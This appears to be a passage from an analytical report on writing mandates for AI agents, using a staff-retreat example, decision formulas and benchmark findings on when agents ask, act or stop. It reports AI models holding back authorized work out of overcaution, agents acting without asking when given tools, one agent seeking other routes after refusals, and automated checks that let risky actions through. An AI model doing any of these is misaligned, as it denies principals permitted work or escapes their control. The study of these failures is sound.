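Adding up the losses item by item can also mislead, because one gap may be enough to make the whole task fail. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, the five models had solved 96% of the complete tasks. They solved an average of 50.5% of the tool-use versions with one piece of information missing and 39.3% of those with two, so the second gap was associated with a much smaller drop than the first. When the models could ask the simulated user questions, their scores rose by an average of 20 points with one piece missing and 34 with two. These comparisons are rough because the versions with one and two gaps came from different tasks, but they suggest that answers become more valuable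 as gaps accumulate.

### Three ways the ranking could change

The common stock of norms is specific to one society and one role. If the year's events take place in three other countries, and each has four customs that matter and differ from British ones, M4 involves 26 norms instead of 14, which is more than the 24 permissions. Since models predict such differences poorly, up to 13 norms could still be open after inference, almost as many as the 14 open permissions. New roles also add norms. Once the agent hires freelancers, it needs to know how a decent client treats them, for example by paying on time.

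So norms can grow fastest while a mandate is expanding into new countries. Their number rises in steps, however, because a second event in Istanbul involves the same customs as the first. This objection matters for a firm opening an office abroad, but a firm that works in one country can mostly ignore it.

The opposite objection applies to permissions, since one general grant can replace many of them. The manager could write, "You may do whatever staff events need, up to £2,000 a contract, but ask before you change or cancel anything." That sentence covers every permission in the grid, so the written list need not grow.

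Firms have long given people such open-ended instructions. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) compared a sales contract, in which the parties settle what the seller will provide, with an employment contract, in which the worker accepts the employer's authority to decide that later, within limits. He used a formal model to find when employment is the better choice and what limits on the employer's authority are rational. M1 is close to a sales contract for a list, while M4 resembles employment, because nobody has to decide in January what the agent may sign in October.

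The comparison with employment is limited because there the employer makes the later decisions. If the firm does the same, it will answer permission requests throughout the year, which spreads the work out without reducing it. A general grant lets the agent decide instead. The limits on authority in an employment contract also protect the worker from the employer's demands, whereas the £2,000 cap protects the firm from its agent.

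People seem to grant an agent broader permissions as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have replaced some approvals with supervision.

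The pattern is similar among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

General grants therefore settle how long the mandate must be, but they don't remove the risk. The manager's sentence allows the agent to hire freelancers, which she may not have considered. By granting a permission that had been open, she has accepted a possible loss without seeing it. A power of attorney reduces this problem by listing acts that general words don't cover, as does her exception for changes and cancellations.

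There may also be fewer exchange rates than there seem to be, if they all follow from a few deeper values. Suppose the firm cares only about profit and keeping its staff. Travel, the programme and contact between teams would then matter only through their effect on the number of resignations. The firm could derive all the other rates from how many pounds it would spend to prevent one resignation, and an eighth goal would not require another preference.

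But the agent would then have to know how many resignations an hour on a coach causes. The firm would have replaced several questions about its preferences with several questions of fact, which nobody may be able to answer. The weak results with digital twins are also discouraging. If a few deeper values explain most of people's choices, the models did not find them. The objection could still hold for some firms, because the preferences of a firm with published priorities and a record of consistent decisions may be easier to infer than an individual's. For now, the manager should assume that each new goal needs its own rate.

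### What it costs to write the items down

Whether an open item belongs in the mandate depends on how much work it takes to describe. In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, Battigalli and Maggi (2002) show that the cost of writing a contract can leave it incomplete in two ways. A contract has discretion when it doesn't describe the required behaviour in enough detail. For example, "Organise the retreat" leaves the agent discretion over deposits. A contract has rigidity when its obligations don't vary enough with circumstances. "Never pay a deposit" is rigid because it would rule out even a refundable £50 deposit.

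*Contracting over Time when Writing is Costly* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2000), an earlier working paper, assigns a writing cost to each of these choices. Describing an action costs *c*, and describing a circumstance costs another *c*. Silence therefore costs nothing, a fixed rule such as "never pay a deposit" costs *c*, and a conditional rule such as "pay a deposit if it is refundable" costs 2*c*.

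Suppose the right decision about a deposit is worth £300 to the firm, and each description takes £30 of the manager's time. Tirole (2008) points out in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* that thinking about contingencies also takes effort, so the £30 should include the time she needs to realise that deposits might come up.

| What the mandate says about deposits | Chance of the right decision | Value | Writing cost | Net value |
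|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conditional rule | 100% | £300 | £60 | £240 |
| A fixed rule | 70% | £210 | £30 | £180 |
| Nothing, and the agent's interests oppose the firm's | 0% | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Nothing, and the agent guesses well | 90% | £270 | £0 | £270 |

In the model, the agent always prefers the opposite of what the principal wants, so leaving something unstated has no value. The result changes if an AI agent tries to help and guesses well. With these figures, the manager should write the conditional rule only if the agent would otherwise be right less than 80% of the time. In a familiar society, she can leave out most norms because the agent would guess them correctly at least that often, but many exchange rates fall below that threshold. The calculation can't justify leaving out a permission the agent needs, because even a correct guess wouldn't authorize it to sign.

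M4 also gives the manager repeated occasions to use what she writes. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) compares conditional clauses with "spot" contracts, which the parties rewrite as circumstances change. Conditional clauses do better when the relationship will last and when circumstances are more uncertain. A contract may also start with fixed clauses and later replace them with conditional ones. The paper cites American natural gas contracts that gained conditional clauses over time.

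For the retreat firm, this suggests approving the first deposit individually and writing a rule if deposits keep coming up. Each approval costs £30 and a rule costs £60, so the rule is cheaper from the third deposit onwards. The manager therefore doesn't need to write all of M4's permissions in January, and by March she will know more about which ones matter.

Higher stakes need not make the text longer either. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, find that even small drafting costs make it best to distinguish only a limited number of cases. Each time the gap between neighbouring cases becomes ten times narrower, the benefit of adding another case falls about a thousandfold, but the cost falls only about a hundredfold. Their upper limit on the number of cases doesn't depend on how much is at stake, which may help explain why billion-dollar contracts still contain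 phrases such as "best efforts".

That model covers a self-interested agent who has private information and acts along a single scale, so it applies more directly to how precise one clause should be than to how many clauses to write. It gives the manager some reason to state a range for the value of an hour, such as £30 to £50, instead of a figure to the nearest pound. It doesn't show that she can omit whole topics. Gaps in very broad agreements cause trouble even when governments draft the text. NBER Reporter (2011) notes that most disputes at the World Trade Organization concern vague provisions or matters that the agreement doesn't mention.

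### Questions and interruptions in practice

Anthropic analysed 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often as tasks got harder, but their interruptions rose more slowly than its questions.

Anthropic also lists the most common reasons the agent stopped. It didn't sort them into norms, permissions and tradeoffs, so the last column below is an interpretation.

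| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops | Closest kind of missing content |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Exchange rate, at least sometimes |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Plain fact |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Any kind |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | Permission |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% | Permission |

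About 23% of the stops look like permission requests. Up to 35% involve a tradeoff, though many choices between approaches are probably technical, with a right answer that doesn't depend on the user's priorities. None of the listed reasons is plainly about a shared norm, which could mean that the agent already knew the norms or that it failed to notice when they applied.

These shares combine tasks of every complexity, so they can't show which kind of question becomes more common as tasks widen. The data come from one product used mainly for software, and Claude itself classified the sessions. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

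The number of questions is a poor measure of the number of gaps. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same incomplete tasks with different descriptions of the user. The model asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Models also differed widely on the same tool-use tasks, with GPT-5.2 asking something in 97% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. Missing permissions are especially likely to go uncounted, since agents in AM-BENCH rarely asked about a missing constraint. The doubling of questions on complex tasks could therefore mean that there were more gaps, or just that agents noticed more of them.

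### A study that would measure growth by kind

A better study would count the decisions that a mandate leaves open, whether or not the agent asks about them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) does part of this. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a classifier listed each session's meaningful decisions and recorded whether the person or the agent made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A better study would also record which of the agent's decisions the instructions had left open, and whether each involved a norm, a permission or a tradeoff.

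Researchers could take 30 real projects from different firms and have each principal write mandates at four widths, as with M1 to M4, for a total of 120 mandates. An agent would carry them out in a simulated workplace, so that unauthorized payments and cancellations did no damage. Two people would then independently sort the open decisions, using the questions about whose word counts and what the principal's "yes" would do, and report how often they agreed.

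The researchers would need a rule for when two decisions count as one item. They could reasonably count them as one if a single sentence from the principal would settle both and add nothing else. Without such a rule, an agent that sends 50 polite emails would seem to need 50 norms.

Breadth also needs its own measure. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) groups tasks by complexity and defines an agent's autonomy as the highest level of complexity it can handle reliably. Complexity alone would not capture everything that widens between M1 and M4. Zhu and Cai separate an agent's authority, how long its objectives and credentials last, and how directly its actions affect the outside world. Some of the mandates should vary only one of these, since a year-long mandate to make lists and a one-day mandate to sign contracts are both wider than M1 but probably leave different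 things unsaid.

The agent would predict the principal's answer to each item before the principal gave it, so that the researchers could see which items it could not infer. The researchers would separately record whether the mandate had already implied each permission. To estimate losses, they would ask principals how much they would pay to undo each wrong decision, before telling them what the agent had done.

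The simplest analysis would fit the curve *count = a × breadthᵇ* to each kind, where a larger *b* means faster growth. If breadth is the number of goals, the illustrative totals for M1 and M4 give a *b* of about 0.7 for norms, 1.4 for exchange rates and 2.0 for permissions. A measured *b* above 1 for norms within a single country would be evidence against the idea of a common stock. If *b* were higher for exchange rates than for permissions, firms should devote more of the extra text in a wide mandate to their priorities than to a schedule of approvals.

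## Deciding whether the agent should infer, ask or leave a matter alone

Each time the agent meets a gap in its mandate, it can act on its best guess, ask the manager, or leave the matter alone. For example, if a hotel offers a wine tasting that the manager would almost certainly refuse, the agent can ignore the offer without asking her.

### When a question is worth its cost

One way to make this choice is to pick the option with the highest expected value. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that did this for scheduling. LookOut read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and used that estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment.

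The same approach applies to the hotel deposit due by Friday. Let *p* be the probability that the manager would approve it, *B* the benefit to the firm of paying if she would approve, *L* the loss from paying if she would refuse, and *c* the loss from asking her.

| What the agent does | She would approve | She would refuse | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays without asking | B | −L | pB − (1 − p)L |
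| Asks, and pays if she agrees | B − c | −c | pB − c |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking beats acting silently when (1 − p)L exceeds c, and it beats doing nothing when pB exceeds c.

Suppose this hotel is worth £200 more to the firm than the next best one, the deposit is £2,000, and a question takes £5 of the manager's time. The agent should then ask if p is between 2.5% and 99.75%. Below that range, a yes is too unlikely to justify the interruption, and above it, the expected loss from booking without asking is less than £5.

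Now suppose the hotel will hold the rooms in return for a £10 cancellation fee. L is then £10, so the agent should ask only if p is between 2.5% and 50%. Above 50%, it should reserve the rooms without asking.

A rough estimate of p is enough for the £10 fee, but for the deposit the agent would have to tell a 99% chance of approval from a 99.8% chance. Models can't be trusted to do that. Wu and colleagues' system for data-sharing permissions was wrong 5.6% of the time even when it answered only if it was confident. At that error rate, paying the deposit without asking would have an expected loss of £112, equal to the cost of 22 questions.

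The cost of a question also varies. Horvitz notes that the values in such a calculation depend on circumstances, such as how absorbed the user is in other work. If interrupting the manager costs £10, asking about the provisional reservation is never the best choice, because it could save at most £10. For the £2,000 deposit, asking is worthwhile at some values of p as long as a question costs less than about £182.

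*Value of Information* (2026) extends the rule to agents that could ask several questions. The agent works out how much each possible answer would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for asking, and picks the question with the largest net gain. It stops asking when no question has a positive net gain.

### Applying the rule to each kind of gap

An agent usually already knows the answer to a question about a shared norm. Asking "May I tell the hotel that a rival quoted £6,000?" costs £5, and the answer should be no. Unfamiliar local customs are an exception, but the agent should ask someone who knows the place about those.

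When the agent is unsure of an exchange rate, such as how much money an hour is worth, asking is worth the expected loss it prevents. Hotel B costs £2,400 more than hotel A and saves 80 hours of travel, so the firm should choose B if an hour is worth more than £30. Suppose the agent thinks an hour is equally likely to be worth £20 or £60.

| Value of an hour | Gain from choosing B over A | Best hotel |
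|---|---|---|
| £20 | −£800 | A |
| £60 | £2,400 | B |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should choose B, which gains £800 on average. If it asks first, it can choose A in the £20 case and avoid the £800 loss. That case has a probability of one half, so asking is worth £400.

Asking is useful only if the answer could change the agent's choice. If the agent thought an hour was worth either £35 or £100, it would be even less sure of the figure, but it would choose B in both cases, so asking would gain nothing.

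The formula doesn't account for whether the agent has permission to act. At p = 99.9% it favours paying the deposit without asking, but predicting that the manager would consent doesn't authorize the payment.

One possible fix is to add a cost *W* for acting without authority, which the firm bears even if the manager would have approved. Asking then beats acting when (1 − p)L + W exceeds c, so if W is more than £5, the agent should ask however sure it is of approval. But the agent could still act without authority whenever asking became expensive enough. A firm that wants its limits kept should therefore forbid the agent to act without asking unless the mandate already implies permission. The agent then only has to decide whether the request is worth making, which it is when pB exceeds c.

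The manager can still use the full formula when she drafts the mandate. If she would approve 80% of reservations with a £10 cancellation fee, the expected loss from letting the agent make them all is £2 per reservation. Reviewing one costs £5, so she should permit them in advance. For £2,000 deposits with the same approval rate, the expected loss is £400 each, so she should decide each one herself.

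### How models choose between acting and asking

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how ten models make this choice. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Most benchmarks count permission requests and information requests together.

Three computer science students labelled the scenarios and often disagreed. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.543 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.437 on which of the four responses was right. Three students are a small, unrepresentative group, but if people with similar training disagree this much, a model can't learn from general opinion when a particular manager wants to hear from it.

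The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature.

| What changes within the pair | Change in how often models acted |
|---|---|
| The user did not ask for this action | −78.3 to −100 points |
| Nobody can undo the action | −16.7 to −63.3 points |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to −65.0 points |
| Other people will see the result | −16.7 to +1.7 points |

The decision rule implies that models should act less often when an action is irreversible or a mistake would have serious consequences, since both raise L. Most did, but by widely varying amounts. These two rows are less reliable than the first, because 13 of the 24 pairs they are based on also differed in some other way.

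In one pair of cases, the agent proposes the same calendar change, but the user asked for it in one case and asked only for a list of conflicts in the other. Models treated the lack of a request as a nearly absolute reason not to act. Students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and a majority still wanted the agent to go ahead in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases. An agent given M1 that also reserved the best of its three hotels would therefore please some managers. The models' stricter approach is the better default, because a manager can easily ask for more initiative but would learn of an unwanted reservation too late to prevent it.

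Agreement with people is a poor test of whether the right factors affect a model's decisions. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for risky words and phrases about missing information. It matched the students' majority label more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, yet raising the stakes never changed how often it acted. A firm can check its own agent by running the same request with a £20 deposit and a £2,000 one.

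Models also asked less when they had to do the work. Pochampally turned the 48 scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, hid the proposed action and let the model ask questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments but stopped to ask anything in only 4.2% of the tasks. Every model's rate fell. The cause is unclear because several things differed between the two settings, but the drop fits the evidence that agents overstep when they work with real tools. An agent that says it would check with the user before paying a deposit may still pay one without asking.

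The most encouraging result came from cases where a written policy determined the right decision. The three models that Pochampally tested were 97.3% to 100% accurate on these, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. The cases were short and artificial, and the students' disagreements suggest that a policy has a lot to settle. Still, a manager can remove much of the difficulty by stating when she wants to be asked.

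### Approvals that nobody reads

An agent can't rely on asking about everything, because people who receive many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A careful reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, the vendor running the study replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

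The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative. A manager who gets one contract a week would probably read it more carefully than a tester reads a fiftieth command.

The decision rule needs adjusting because it assumes that the manager always gives the answer she would give on reflection. Suppose she catches only a fraction *q* of the requests she ought to refuse. Asking then beats acting without asking when q(1 − p)L exceeds c, and beats doing nothing when pB − (1 − p)(1 − q)L exceeds c. With q at 13.6%, asking about the £2,000 deposit is best only when p is between about 90% and 98%. With an attentive manager, the range is 2.5% to 99.75%. If p is below 90%, the agent would do better to leave the deposit alone than to ask the inattentive manager.

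Each extra question may therefore make the user's answers to other questions less reliable, as well as taking up time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases in which agents damaged files. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

Fatigue also makes past approvals a less reliable guide for an agent that might learn from them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

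A better request states the consequences and needs only a yes or no. Pochampally answered agents' questions with the fixed reply "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent carried out the action after 97.5% of simple permission questions, 75.0% of questions that mixed permission with a request for information, and 33.3% of questions about timing. The retreat agent could write, "May I pay the Grange Hotel a £2,000 deposit by Friday? We lose it if we cancel." It should ask separately whether the staff would prefer June or September.

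### Checks that hold up authorized work

A firm could have a second model, instead of a person, review the agent's actions. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. But a cautious reviewer can stop work that the firm has already approved.

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave models 106 descriptions of an agent about to act at work, together with the available evidence, and asked whether the action should go ahead. Asking a person counted as holding the action back. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, models wrongly held back 28.1% of authorized actions and allowed 1.0% of unsafe ones.

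Many of the needless holds came when an action resembled a famous scandal. All 30 combinations correctly stopped a plan to send 12,400 debt notices based on a method that legal review had found unlawful. But 24 also held back a single notice even though signed checks had confirmed the legal basis, the debt and the procedure. All 30 blocked a credit limit increase that had passed its fairness checks.

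The rates depend on who decides which actions are acceptable and which scenarios are included. When Serdar and Mertayak used the majority view of three human raters instead of their own labels, needless holds rose to 41.1% and wrongly allowed actions fell to 0.36%. When they excluded 17 scenarios in which software had added a possibly misleading warning, needless holds were 19.4% and wrongly allowed actions were 1.25%. Needless holds outnumber wrongly allowed actions in every version, but the authorized cases may have been harder to judge. The models also only read descriptions of the scenarios, and Pochampally's results suggest they would be less cautious when using tools.

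Ordinary work contains fewer close calls. In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' coding agents, the company's automated check blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. But in a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent to the action.

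The cost of a needless hold depends on whether someone answers in time. If the check holds 28.1% of authorized deposits and the manager replies before Friday, the questions cost an average of £1.41 per authorized deposit. If nobody replies, the firm loses the £200 benefit of each held deposit, an average of £56 per authorized deposit. Wrongly allowing 1.0% of unauthorized £2,000 deposits costs an average of £20 per attempt. A cautious check therefore suits this firm only if someone is available to clear the deposits it holds.

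### Ways to need fewer questions

A standing grant answers a whole class of permission requests in advance. People already make such grants, but often too broadly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that unrestricted grants silently widen what the agent can do. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. When a new design offered an "Always Allow" with a defined boundary, participants chose it 3.5 times as often as the unrestricted version in the comparison system. The study was small, but it suggests that limits don't put people off.

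A grant may also be unsuitable in situations the manager didn't foresee, so it should be limited to a set amount and have an end date. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) suggests a practical way to organise grants for people who don't write software. It groups permissions by everyday consequences, such as spending, sending, deleting and using private information.

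An agent does better to ask its questions about goals and priorities together at the start. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents began work with information missing and received it at a set point. On short tasks with software tools, agents that learned the missing goal 10% of the way through succeeded on 78% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 80% for agents given complete instructions. Agents that learned it 30% of the way through succeeded on 50%, and by 70% of the way the information no longer helped. Missing inputs, such as which file to use, were worth supplying until about halfway.

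The timing effect was much weaker on a set of harder office tasks, where agents mostly failed even with full instructions. But agents that chose for themselves when to ask did so late or never. GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash not at all. Newer models may be better, but a manager can avoid the problem by requiring a plan and a list of questions before the agent contacts any hotels. She may also read a plan more carefully than a series of permission requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes and only 3% of individual permission requests.

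The agent can't ask about everything at the start, because it doesn't yet know what deposit a hotel will require. It can still avoid a hasty decision by taking a reversible step. When a system is unsure, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week. The retreat agent can prepare a contract without signing it, or reserve rooms that the firm can release. This reduces the possible loss from £2,000 to £10. But the hotel may lose other customers while it holds the rooms, and L should include that loss too.

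Permissions can also be limited to one task. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed a system in which a bank or shop works out from the user's instruction exactly which operation to expect. If a user asks to pay a quarter of a $400 balance, the bank accepts a payment of $100 but not $101, and no permission remains afterwards. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 spending cap, which is much looser, doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100. In their tests, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered operations.

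Their design assumes an unambiguous instruction, so it can't interpret "organise the retreat". It would work well after the manager has approved a particular deposit to a particular hotel.

| Remedy | Best use in M3 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standing grant with limits | Small, refundable purchases | May not fit later events |
| Questions together at the start | The purpose of the retreat and the value of travel time | The agent doesn't yet know the terms on offer |
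| Reversible draft | Provisional reservations and unsigned contracts | The delay may cost the hotel or the firm something |
| Task-scoped permission | Paying one approved deposit | Needs an exact instruction and support from the bank or seller |

Not every product offers all of these. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. If the software lacks a setting that a firm needs, the firm may have to write that rule into the mandate instead.

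### A one-page mandate for the retreat

The mandate below covers permissions and data access first, then the desired result. Huang and colleagues recommend this order because agents rarely ask when a constraint is unclear.

It leaves out most shared norms and turns the rest into steps. The £50 line lets the agent settle small tradeoffs alone, since a 10% chance of a £50 mistake has the same expected cost as one question. The instruction about refusals addresses a case in *Let the Agent Do It?*, in which an interviewee's agent kept trying other approaches after the interviewee had refused several requests.

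The firm should still set the £500 limit on the agent's payment card. The amounts are examples for this firm.

> Organise a two-day staff retreat in September for 40 people, costing no more than £12,000 in all. The main aim is for people from different teams to get to know each other. Without asking me, you may write to hotels, coach firms and trainers with our dates and guest numbers; read the reply forms and, until we have fixed the date, check when staff are free; reserve rooms that we can cancel for £10 or less; spend up to £500 with any one supplier and £1,500 in all, on refundable terms; and archive, but not delete, files in the events folder. Don't split a purchase to stay within a limit. Ask me before you make any other payment or commitment, change or cancel an agreement, reveal our top price or another hotel's quote, share payment details, or pass work to another agent. Contracts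 above £500 need a director's approval, which I will get. Send suppliers only the personal details that guests have agreed to share, and if a guest hasn't answered, ask the guest. Value an hour of anyone's travel at £40, up to two hours each way, and pay up to £160 to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide. Don't choose a date that fewer than 30 people can make, whatever it saves. If a choice you are allowed to make could cost us no more than £50, make it and tell me afterwards. Read the reply forms before you shortlist venues. Tell suppliers that you are an AI agent working for us. Release the other hotels on the day you book. Refer disputes about money to me. Before you contact anyone, send me a plan and all your questions about aims and priorities. After that, ask for one approval at a time, in a form I can answer with yes or no, and give the amount, the deadline and what we lose if we cancel.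 I answer by 5 p.m. on working days, and if I don't reply, the answer is no. If I refuse, don't look for another way to do the same thing. A yes covers only the item you asked about. All these permissions end when the retreat does.
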